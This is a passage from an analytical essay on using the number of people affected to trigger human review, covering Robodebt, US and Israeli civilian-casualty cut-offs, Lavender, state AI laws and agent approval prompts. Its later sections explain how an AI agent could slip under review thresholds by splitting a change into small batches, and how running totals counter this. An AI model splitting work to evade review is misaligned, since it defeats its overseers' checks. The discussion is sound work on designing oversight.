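This result depends on two favourable assumptions, one of which is that each review gives an independent chance of noticing the fault. But a reviewer who shares the misunderstanding behind the rule will approve the sixteenth case as readily as the first. A bank would do better to use several reviewers with different expertise, including someone who checks whether the rule is lawful.

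The other assumption is that the fault appears in every case. If it affects one case in five, a randomly chosen case has a 10% chance of exposing it, and the bank needs 44 reviews to be 99% sure of finding it. If it affects one in 1,000, the bank needs about 9,200. Rare faults call for a deliberately varied sample. An officer testing income averaging on 20 people with steady wages might find nothing wrong with the amounts, but testing it on one student with a summer job could reveal the problem.

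Finding the fault in Robodebt did not stop the scheme, which was the harder problem. In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers told the Department of Social Services that averaging didn't comply with legislation. LSJ reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, a tribunal later rejected averaging repeatedly in individual appeals, but the scheme ran until 2019. Each ruling was in effect a careful human review of an early case. It helped the person who had appealed, but the agency kept averaging other people's income.

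The Commission also criticises outside checks, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, as ineffective, according to extracts in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. In the review rule, c should therefore be the chance that a review leads to a correction, which may be far lower than the chance that the reviewer spots the error. Reviewing an early sample protects people whose cases come later only if somebody is required to pause the remaining cases when a reviewer finds a fault.

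### Would Canada's directive have helped?

The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive covers simple rule-based systems as well as AI, but not systems that only automate a calculation or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. Income averaging was a calculation, but it replaced officers' enquiries into what people had actually earned, and the law didn't prescribe it. A system like Robodebt would therefore probably fall under the directive, although a department that wrongly believed the law allowed averaging might have concluded that the system was excluded.

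It's less clear that such a system would reach Level III. Officials who believed the debts were real could have described the financial effects as moderate and the decisions as reversible, since an agency can refund money. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which one is correct. Adding a question about the number of people affected wouldn't fix this by itself. Even if the question were worth eight points, as much as the whole section on the type of decision, it would raise the score by less than five percentage points.

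The directive's checks on the rule itself might have done more to stop Robodebt. A department must consult its lawyers at the start of any automation project. From Level II upward, it must also have at least one qualified expert review the system and publish the review or a summary. These checks take about the same amount of work however many people the system affects, and a published objection is harder to ignore than one that stays inside a department. The 2024 draft would also require departments to record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct problems, so a department that kept losing appeals should then change its system.

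### Being shut out everywhere

Correlation can also concentrate errors on the same people. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by one private company acting alone isn't usually a moral wrong. Someone an employer rejects for a silly reason can still apply elsewhere. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, the silly reason can shut that person out of a range of opportunities.

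Suppose each of 100,000 people applies to 10 banks for an account, and each bank wrongly refuses a tenth of them. That makes 100,000 wrongful refusals, an average of one per person. If the banks' errors are independent, each person's chance of being refused by all 10 is one in 10 billion. If all the banks use the same system, 90,000 people get no refusals and 10,000 can't open an account at any of the 10.

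A trigger that counts wrong decisions gives both situations the same weight. Counting the people harmed could make the shared system look better, because it wrongly refuses 10,000 people, while the separate systems wrongly refuse about 65,000 at least once. Creel and Hellman object to how much of one person's life a system controls, which N doesn't measure.

A full aggregationist might say that this isn't a separate wrong. The tenth refusal is much worse than the first because it leaves someone without a bank account, so an accurate estimate of h already includes that harm. This works for a regulator who can see all 10 banks. A single bank sees only its own refusal, and will underestimate the harm unless it knows that its competitors use the same system.

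Creel and Hellman suggest introducing some randomness so that the same people aren't rejected every time. This spreads mistakes around, but it could mean knowingly using a less accurate system for some applicants. A shared system can instead send rejected applicants to a human reviewer, which keeps its accuracy for most people and gives those it wrongly rejects another chance. That second chance matters even more at a benefits agency such as the one that ran Robodebt, because people had no competing agency to turn to.

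### The case for a flat right

A person's right to a human decision arguably shouldn't depend on how many others are in the same position. If an automated system wrongly cancels a woman's disability benefit, she loses just as much whether or not 10,000 other people lose theirs too. Taurek's refusal to add up different people's losses supports a rule that applies regardless of how many people are affected, although a person can accept the right without accepting Taurek's whole view.

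A human decision may also have value beyond catching mistakes, because someone hears the woman's side, gives reasons and takes responsibility for the result. A trigger based only on expected harm leaves this out. When reviewers are scarce, it can also keep people with unusual circumstances waiting, because a bulk change will often score higher.

The main practical objection to a flat trigger is the workload, because the number of human decisions grows in proportion to the number of cases. If an officer needed half an hour for each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices, the agency would need about 260 people working on them full-time. With fewer, it would have to slow down or let officers approve cases almost unread. A human decision in every case also wouldn't necessarily stop a shared error, since officers who believed averaging was lawful could have signed each debt in good faith.

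A flat rule based on severity also does not protect people below its cutoff. Under the directive, the unemployment claimants in the Canadian example have no right to a human decision, no matter how many of their claims the model gets wrong.

These objections are reasons not to use a flat rule alone. A right to a human decision sets a minimum for each person, and a government can still take extra care over a rule that will affect many people. The two kinds of review also needn't compete much for staff. On the bank's figures, 19 early reviews are enough for a shared fault that could harm a million customers, which leaves almost all of the reviewers' time for individual cases.

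For an AI agent, the timing of these early reviews matters as much as their number. Robodebt sent out its notices over several years, so the agency had many chances to stop. An agent could finish 100,000 account changes before a reviewer opens the first one. It should make the first few changes, or prepare them without applying them, and then wait for the reviewers' decision. If it later learns that a customer successfully challenged a change, it should pause every remaining change that relies on the same rule.

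## Air strikes that need higher approval when more civilians may die

Canada's questionnaire hardly counts people, but for about 15 years the United States military used the expected number of civilian deaths to decide who had to approve an air strike. Planners estimated how many civilians each strike would kill. If the estimate was above a fixed number, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the commander had to get approval from someone more senior. This is a step threshold that changes who makes the decision without determining the outcome.

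Defense Daily, a trade publication, traces the practice to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, when an American drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car with four people around him. Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, thought the four were bodyguards. A lawyer at US Central Command said nobody could prove it and told the general in charge not to fire, and Omar drove away. According to Gersten, Central Command held a conference some months later to agree in advance on limits for the number of civilians near a target, mainly so that commanders could answer lawyers and others who questioned their decisions. If the limit was six and four civilians were nearby, the commander could go ahead.

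### Who had to say yes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve every target with an estimate of more than 30 civilian casualties, according to *Off Target*, a Human Rights Watch report from that year that the International Committee of the Red Cross reprints in part. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the air force reviewed strikes for civilian harm "with excruciating pain".

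Later cut-offs depended on the campaign and the target. For much of the Obama administration the cut-off for most targets was zero, so a commander who expected even one civilian death had to seek higher approval. The administration relaxed this at the end of 2016. Gersten said that the cut-off for Osama bin Laden would have been 30. Depending on the case, a request could go to the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or the president.

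Gersten, deputy commander for operations in the campaign against ISIS, recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilian deaths. Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. Officers may have dropped weaker proposals because they didn't want to wake a general for them, so the review could have had an effect even though Austin's answers alone suggest it had none (c = 0 in the review rule). A record of approved requests can't show how often officers dropped proposals for this reason.

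### Why the Pentagon dropped the numbers

The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018 and later told Defense Daily that it had found them neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired air force general, argued that a value of zero was far stricter than international law, and that it prolonged the war and gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities. Gersten thought that no number agreed in advance could allow for the confusion and speed of combat. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, objected that the military never compared predicted deaths with actual deaths. His own team had relied on old census figures.

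The Pentagon replied that too many things affect civilian deaths for anyone to measure how well one estimating tool works. But Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said measuring this was practical and necessary, because predicted and actual harm differed. Other critics called the cut-off itself a war crime. In *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, Graham (2018) rejects that charge because the cut-off does not meet the state-of-mind requirement in the International Criminal Court's statute.

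The cut-offs also had defenders. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that a number forces commanders to discuss, before a campaign starts, how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Chris Woods, who directed a group that monitors civilian harm, saw strong evidence that civilians fare better when the number is low. Some of that pattern could arise because commanders can set lower numbers in easier battles. Garlasco's objection is serious, but it is a better reason to improve the estimates than to abolish the cut-off, because a commander who weighs each strike without one still relies on the same estimates.

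### The American rules in 2026

The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) set out how to estimate civilian harm. Its next version dropped the cut-offs, so American doctrine no longer has a standard number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. Military planners must still estimate and weigh the harm, and particular operations may have their own secret limits.

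The Department of Defense's main policy on civilian harm, *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), requires commands to assess reports of civilian deaths in a standard way. It was still in force in May 2026, when the DoD Inspector General (2026) warned that the department might not be complying with it. Officials had proposed major changes to the policy in February 2025. The defence secretary had not announced a decision, but commands had already lost or reassigned many of their civilian-harm staff. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

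The approval level required for lethal force has also fallen. This was among the changes that more than a dozen current and former national security personnel described in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). By August 2026, it was possible that criticism of civilian deaths would lead the Pentagon to restore part of the civilian-protection programme, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

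The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, says it follows the law and often does more than the law requires. According to its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), American operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, all in three air strikes in Yemen. Officials were still assessing 15 other incidents there. Even counts made after a strike can be unreliable. For one of the three strikes, the report's table gives 68 dead and 47 injured, while its text gives 47 dead and 68 injured.

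### What journalists reported about Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostage. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to describe how the Israeli army approved strikes in the following weeks.

The officers said an AI system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. The army approved its wide use after staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90% correct. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, checking only that the person was a man. That check could not detect a male civilian Lavender had marked by mistake.

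Two of the officers said the army allowed strikes on junior suspects to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. For senior commanders, it several times approved strikes that it expected to kill more than 100. Another officer defended the quick checks and thought only senior targets were worth an analyst's time. On this account, human attention increased with the target's rank, so 20 civilians living near a junior suspect got less attention than 20 living near a commander.

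In December 2024 the New York Times published its own investigation, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters summary, describes an order that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on a wide range of targets when up to 20 civilians might die. Country News and Broome Advertiser, reporting on the same investigation, say the military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk. From November the military halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk in each strike on a low-level target, but its rules stayed far looser than before the war. The Jerusalem Post gives the prewar limits.

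| Force and period | Target | Civilians a strike could put at risk | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Iraq, 2003 | Any | 30 before the defence secretary had to approve | ICRC |
| US, against ISIS, until late 2016 | Most | 0 before a senior officer had to approve | Defense Daily |
| Israel, earlier conflicts | Not specified | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Israel, October 2023 | Low-ranking | 15 or 20 | +972 Magazine |
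| Israel, from November 2023 | Low-ranking | Half the earlier number | Broome Advertiser |
| Israel, late 2023 | Senior commanders | More than 100 on several occasions | +972 Magazine |

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints its statement in full. The military says it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of people to attack. It says analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. It also says commanders must weigh the expected military advantage of every strike against the expected civilian harm, and don't proceed if the harm would be excessive. It accuses Hamas of operating from homes, hospitals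 and schools and using civilians as shields, and it denies having had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

A military spokesman said in social media posts, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), that no Hamas member was "automatically approved" for attack when 15 to 20 casualties were expected, and that the military had targeted nobody when 100 were expected. The military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but said that its forces had consistently followed the law. A senior officer told the newspaper that commanders had changed the rules because they believed Israel's existence was at stake.

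*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't settle all of this without access to the systems. The two sides directly contradict each other about strikes with 100 expected deaths, but they may be closer on the lower figure of 20. The newspaper's report and the spokesman's denial could both be true if a mid-ranking officer had authority to risk up to 20 civilians but still had to decide each case. The important question would then be whether officers really weighed each case, and the military and the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine disagree about that.

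### A number that turns into permission

Under a limit of 20, a mid-ranking officer may judge a strike expected to kill 19 civilians, but might still be obliged to refuse it. People can easily come to read such a limit as permission, because anyone who stays below it needs nobody's consent. Gersten's account suggests that the American cut-offs were partly meant as permission from the start. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that officers could carry out a strike on a junior suspect that would kill 20 civilians "even without special permission", and that in practice proportionality did not exist.

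A low limit can still protect people, even if officers read it this way. Another source recalled that the limit for junior suspects dropped to five after the first week, which made attacks very difficult because officers couldn't bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The army later raised the limit.

The bank's step threshold of 5,000 accounts has the same weakness. Suppose its agent wants to change 4,000 accounts and estimates a 1% chance of a mistake. Below the step, the agent asks for a review only if the chance is above 2%, so it goes ahead. At 100 per customer, the expected loss is 4,000, and a review costing 1 would have saved half of it. The bank could require the agent to record the expected loss for every change, and have a manager regularly inspect the changes that fall just short of the limit.

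### A legal test without a number

Strikes above and below any cut-off must also meet the legal test of proportionality. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Five expected deaths may be too many for a minor target, while a much larger number may be lawful if the military advantage is great. A fixed limit for a whole class of targets fits this test only if the targets are about equally important. +972 Magazine's sources said that the limit for junior suspects applied regardless of their military importance.

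The test is hard to audit because the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, and two honest commanders can disagree about what is excessive. A cut-off can't resolve that disagreement, but it can ensure that a more senior person takes responsibility for the decision.

An AI agent's operator could use the number of people affected to decide who reviews a change, and the reviewer could then ask whether the change's benefit justifies the risk. The review rule doesn't account for this benefit. Freezing 10,000 accounts to stop a fraud in progress may be justified even if some are frozen wrongly, but a cosmetic change to the same accounts isn't worth making if it causes even a few late fees.

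### When the estimate is wrong

On 17 March 2017, an American strike on two snipers in Mosul, Iraq, set off explosives that ISIS had planted in the building and killed more than 100 civilians. The general who approved the strike did not know that they were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and accounts conflict about what commanders knew of the risk. If planners expect no civilian deaths, a strike doesn't go to a higher commander for approval, even when the cut-off is zero.

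In Gaza, according to the New York Times, the Israeli military often estimated the risk to civilians by measuring mobile phone use across an area instead of watching a particular building. Human Rights Watch (2024) warns that phone data can make an area look empty when it isn't, because the war had cut off electricity and damaged the telephone network. Suppose a building normally houses 50 people and phone activity nearby has fallen to a fifth of its usual level. The model would estimate that 10 people are inside. If half the people still there can't charge their phones, the true number is 20. With a limit of 15, the strike would not be sent for higher approval, though it should be. A power cut also makes the estimates too low for every building in the area, much as income averaging repeated one mistake across many debts.

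Even when errors in estimating civilian deaths are unbiased, underestimates do more damage than overestimates because they can let a strike go ahead without a senior officer's review. An overestimate can send the case to a senior officer, who may notice the error. Someone who wants to carry out the strike also has a reason to prefer the lower of two plausible figures.

A trigger based on the average can also miss a serious risk. Suppose a building has an 80% chance of holding five people and a 20% chance of holding 100. The expected number is 24, so a strike would fall below a cut-off of 30 despite the 20% chance of endangering 100 people. If the trigger used the highest plausible number instead, the strike would need higher approval.

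A bank's agent can count accounts exactly and still misjudge the number of people affected. Lowering the payment limit on 100 business accounts could delay wages for 50,000 employees who don't appear in the query. The agent should estimate how many people depend on the accounts and report a range. The bank can then compare each estimate with the complaints and losses that follow, the check Garlasco said the Pentagon never made.

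### Many strikes below the limit

With a cut-off of 30 expected civilian deaths, a single strike with an estimate of 31 would go to the defence secretary, but a hundred strikes with estimates of 29 each would not, even though together they would be expected to kill 2,900 civilians. The cut-off doesn't limit the total across strikes, and neither does the proportionality test when commanders apply it to each attack separately.

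Automation widens this gap by supplying more targets. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people. A limit of 15 civilians for each of them would alone allow 555,000 deaths, about a quarter of Gaza's population, though the army did not strike every suspect and many of them had neighbours or relatives in common. An error rate of 10%, which officers regarded as tolerable, would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. One officer said that on days with too few targets the army attacked people with lower ratings, which can raise the total number of deaths without any change to the limit per strike.

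Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, or at least 2,040 in total. The Israeli military reportedly removed a daily limit that controlled this kind of total. The limit would have required someone to keep a running count and stop or refer further strikes once it was reached.

A bank could give its agent a similar budget, for instance 5,000 customers a day across all unreviewed changes. This would also stop the agent from splitting one large change into small ones to avoid review. The budget should count expected harm as well as customers, or a day of harmless address corrections would use it up. Staff might treat the budget as an allowance, so a manager should look into any steady rise in the daily total, even if it stays under the limit.

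## AI laws and company frameworks that start at a number of deaths or users

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, and all three define "catastrophic risk" by the same number of victims. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This is a step threshold, like the military cut-offs, but none of the duties attached to it requires a human to approve an AI system's action.

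The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A mistake by a bank's AI agent doesn't meet this condition, however many customers it hurts.

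### What the number 50 sets off

Whether a company has duties under SB 53 depends on its size and its models. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the heavier duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. The number 50 determines which risks these large developers have to deal with:

- They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.
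- When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of those risks.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. This is the closest the law comes to requiring human approval, but it applies to the model as a whole, and the law doesn't specify when the company should refuse to release it.

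All developers of covered models, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The threshold of 50 doesn't apply to some of these reports. A single injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a model or from the theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Under an earlier draft, a developer would have had to report such a theft even if nobody was hurt. The state would then have learned of a stolen model before it harmed anyone, when a warning is most useful.

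New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with a higher threshold of 100 deaths (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that threshold, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act uses California's definition and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

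Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Springfield Business Journal describes as modelled on the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same definition and a 72-hour deadline, and adds an annual independent audit of whether large developers comply. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but in Illinois the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

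### Where the number came from

In July 2025 the California bill still set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September the threshold was 50. The committee's September analysis lists about a dozen amendments but doesn't explain this one. The new number matches the British criterion for industrial accidents, which may be a coincidence.

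Between July and September, the limit for victims fell from 100 to 50, while the limit for property damage stayed at $1 billion. If the two limits are meant to mark equally bad outcomes, one victim was equivalent to $10 million in property damage in July and $20 million in September. It seems unlikely that anyone calculated one limit from the other.

Legislators ask developers in the law's opening findings to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Under that standard, the care required would increase with the number of people at risk, but the definition treats 60 victims the same as six million. Companies may add higher tiers in their own frameworks, but don't have to.

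The number may also be hard to change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but it isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of that state's law in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

### OpenAI's two definitions

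OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, set a much higher bar in April 2025, defining "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI said it wanted the worst risks to get attention that matched their size, and that its other safety measures covered many smaller harms. This is a good reason to have a separate tier for the largest disasters, but it doesn't explain why the tier starts at thousands of people instead of hundreds.

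OpenAI's duties under this framework start when a model reaches a defined level of capability. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. This put Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards, without OpenAI having to predict a particular number of deaths.

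OpenAI uses a lower number for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. Unlike the state laws, this threshold doesn't count serious injuries. However, OpenAI also commits to covering catastrophic risks as California defines them, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may use a different definition.

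The higher bar may not last. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation in May, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The September post about Astra still linked to the April 2025 update. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on another framework, which would require structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before training continues.

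### Counting users instead of victims

Two EU laws set thresholds by the number of people a service reaches, whether or not it harms them. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, has extra duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks they pose to society every year, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The legislators recorded that the threshold is a tenth of the EU's population, though they could have chosen a different fraction. The European Commission can adjust the number as the population changes.

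The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate other models after weighing several criteria, including reach, which the Act presumes to be high when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reaching that number counts towards designation but does not trigger it automatically, so it is weaker than a true step threshold. Designation requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

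| Rule | Number | What it counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 | Deaths and serious injuries in one incident | Publish a framework and risk summaries, report incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 50 | The same | Similar, with 72 hours to report |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | More than 50 | The same | Similar, with 72 hours to report and annual audits from 2028 |
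| Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands | Deaths and grave injuries | Safeguards for models with the relevant capabilities |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million | Monthly users in the EU | Yearly risk assessment, risk reduction and audit |
| AI Act | 10,000 | Registered business users in the EU | None directly, but it supports a designation that brings duties |

A company can count its users before any harm occurs, and a user threshold can cover widespread small harms that would never cause 50 deaths. But the number of users is a crude measure of how many people are affected. A bank with 10 million customers and a village bakery each count as one business user, so a model that 500 banks use may affect far more people than one that 10,000 bakeries use.

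### What a step does well and badly

A good threshold is easy to check. California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can easily tell early on whether a definition applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power and revenue do well on both criteria. Business groups seeking amendments to SB 53 asked for a "brightline threshold" for the activities that employees could report as dangerous.

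The threshold of 50 victims works less well because someone has to forecast the number. SB 53 also sets no minimum probability, requiring only that the risk be foreseeable and material. Its definition excludes a one-in-10 chance of killing 40 people, which would cause four deaths on average, but could include a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 60, which would cause 0.06.

A step also keeps the number of cases manageable. Suppose AI incidents became ten times rarer for every tenfold increase in victims, as on the British limit line. If 1,000 incidents a year harmed at least one person, about 20 would harm 50 or more. If none harmed more than 5,000, those 20 would account for somewhat more than half of all victims. An agency could then learn about most of the harm by reading only 2% of the reports, but it would miss about 3,500 victims a year.

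The results are hard to defend near the threshold, where an incident that seriously injures 51 people qualifies but one that kills 50 and destroys exactly $1 billion of property does not.

Thresholds based on the size of a model or its developer can also miss dangerous models that are small or come from small developers. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. Industry groups later made a similar complaint about SB 53's revenue threshold, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The legislature accepted in its findings that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks, and left them to future laws.

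### Why splitting changes the score

Splitting a large action can bring each part under a step threshold, such as the bank's limit of 5,000 accounts, and can also change the action's total score. For example, a change to 9,000 accounts could be split into ten batches of 900.

| Scaling rule | Score of one change to 9,000 accounts | Total score of ten changes to 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, g = 1 | 1 | 10 |
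| Logarithmic, g = 1 + ln N | 10.1 | 78 |
| Square root, g = √N | 95 | 300 |
| Linear, g = N | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Superlinear, g = N² | 81,000,000 | 8,100,000 |

For any rule of the form g(N) = N^a, cutting an action into m equal batches multiplies the total score by m^(1 − a). This factor is 1 only when a = 1. The result holds for rules of other forms too:

1. Suppose that splitting an action never changes its total score.
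2. Then an action that affects N people has the same score as N actions that affect one person each.
3. Each of those has a score of g(1) = 1, so the total is N.
4. Therefore g(N) = N, which is the linear rule.

A company therefore has to use a linear rule if it wants its records to show the same stakes however its staff or agents divide the work. This bookkeeping argument holds whether or not harms to different people add up morally.

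Even a linear rule lets an agent escape review by splitting a change into batches. If a score of 1,000 triggers human review, a change that scores 9,000 goes to a human, but ten batches that score 900 each go through. The same is true of any rule that gives 900 people a lower score than 1,000 people. Splitting doesn't work under a flat rule, because each batch gets the same score as the whole change.

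Including the probability of a mistake in the rule makes it harder for an agent to avoid review by splitting up a change. With the bank's earlier figures and a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake, a linear rule requires review of any change that affects more than 20 accounts. To avoid review, the agent would have to make 450 separate changes instead of ten, though software could still do that in seconds.

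### Counting across batches

With a threshold of 1,000 people per action, all ten batches of 900 customers go through unreviewed. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the same mistake affects every batch, and each affected customer would lose 100, the expected loss is 900. One review of the whole change would cost 1 and save 450 on average. The agent may split the change this way without trying to avoid oversight, for example if the bank's database accepts at most 900 records at a time.

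The remedy is to add up the people affected by successive actions, but the bank has to decide what happens to the count after a review.

| How the bank counts | Reviews | Accounts changed before the first review |
|---|---|---|
| Each batch separately | 0 | All 9,000, with no review |
| Running total, back to zero after each review | 5 | 900 |
| Running total that never resets | 9 | 900 |
| Whole task, declared in advance | 1 | 0 |

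Declaring the whole task in advance is clearly best when the agent knows the task's size, because it protects the first 900 customers and takes the least of the reviewer's time. The running total is a useful backstop, because an agent may underestimate a task or receive it in pieces. But if the count resets after each review, the reviewer sees only every second batch, and 4,500 accounts change without a check.

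The bank also has to choose how long to keep counting. With a daily total, an agent that changes 900 accounts a day can make 328,500 changes in a year without ever reaching the threshold. The daily budget suggested for air strikes and bank accounts has this weakness. If the total never expires, an agent that corrects 50 unrelated addresses a day will trigger a needless review after 20 days. A better approach is to keep a separate total for each instruction, piece of code or decision rule, and to keep counting for as long as it is active.

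The total should cover all the bank's agents. Otherwise, ten agents could each change 900 accounts without any of them reaching the limit. The total should also count repeated changes to the same people, because ten changes to the same 900 customers' accounts affect only 900 people but give each of them ten chances of being harmed.

### What counts as a single incident

SB 53 doesn't define "single incident", so whether harm reaches the law's limits can depend on how someone divides up events. For example, an AI agent acting without human oversight might steal $5 million from each of 300 companies, for a total of $1.5 billion. If the thefts are one incident, they exceed the property limit, but if they are 300 incidents, none comes close. The July 2025 draft would have avoided most of this doubt because it covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The legislature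 dropped the last two terms when it lowered the number of victims, so the final law is stricter about one large event and more lenient about a series of smaller ones.

There is a reasonable case for the narrower wording, but it only supports leaving unrelated harms out of the total. Suppose a model has a billion users, and each has a one-in-10-million chance per year of suffering a serious injury to which the model contributes. That makes 100 injuries a year. If the law added up all such harms, any sufficiently popular model would pass the threshold, which would then mostly measure popularity. This argument doesn't apply to 300 thefts by the same agent, and the July wording would have treated those thefts differently from the unrelated injuries.

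Even that wording might miss some connected harms. Suppose the same safeguard fails ten times, letting ten attackers who have never met use a model's help to make chemical weapons, and each attacker injures 40 people. The attacks would have 400 victims and a shared cause, but they wouldn't be part of a common scheme. The developer could argue that it needn't report any of them, since none had more than 50 victims and nobody lost control of the model.

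Developers can't choose how many people an attacker injures, so they have less opportunity than an AI agent to split one event into smaller ones in advance, but they have some freedom in how they describe events afterwards. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary could reveal a pattern across small cases, but it will include only incidents that a developer or a member of the public has reported. A law could make splitting harder by defining an incident as all the harm that results from one fault, one failed safeguard or one campaign, however long that harm takes to occur.

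## Approval prompts in AI agents

None of the three state laws settles when an AI agent must stop and ask before it acts, so agent makers and their customers have to decide. Most agents ask by showing an approval prompt, a message that describes an action, and waiting for the user to allow or refuse it. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all published rules for their agents, mostly based on the type of action, such as deleting data or spending money. In its general guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic does mention the number of people affected, but doesn't specify how much it should count.

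### A factor without a weight

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its main Claude models. It lists eight factors that affect how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm. One is breadth, meaning how many people the harm affects, and the document says that wide-scale harms to society are generally worse than contained ones. The other seven include the probability of the harm, its severity and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people involved.

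The phrase "generally worse" rules out treating a mistake as equally serious however many people it affects, but it fits any rule under which seriousness rises with that number. Two copies of Claude could both follow the guidance even if one treated a mistake in 10,000 accounts as ten times as serious as a mistake in one account and the other treated it as 10,000 times as serious.

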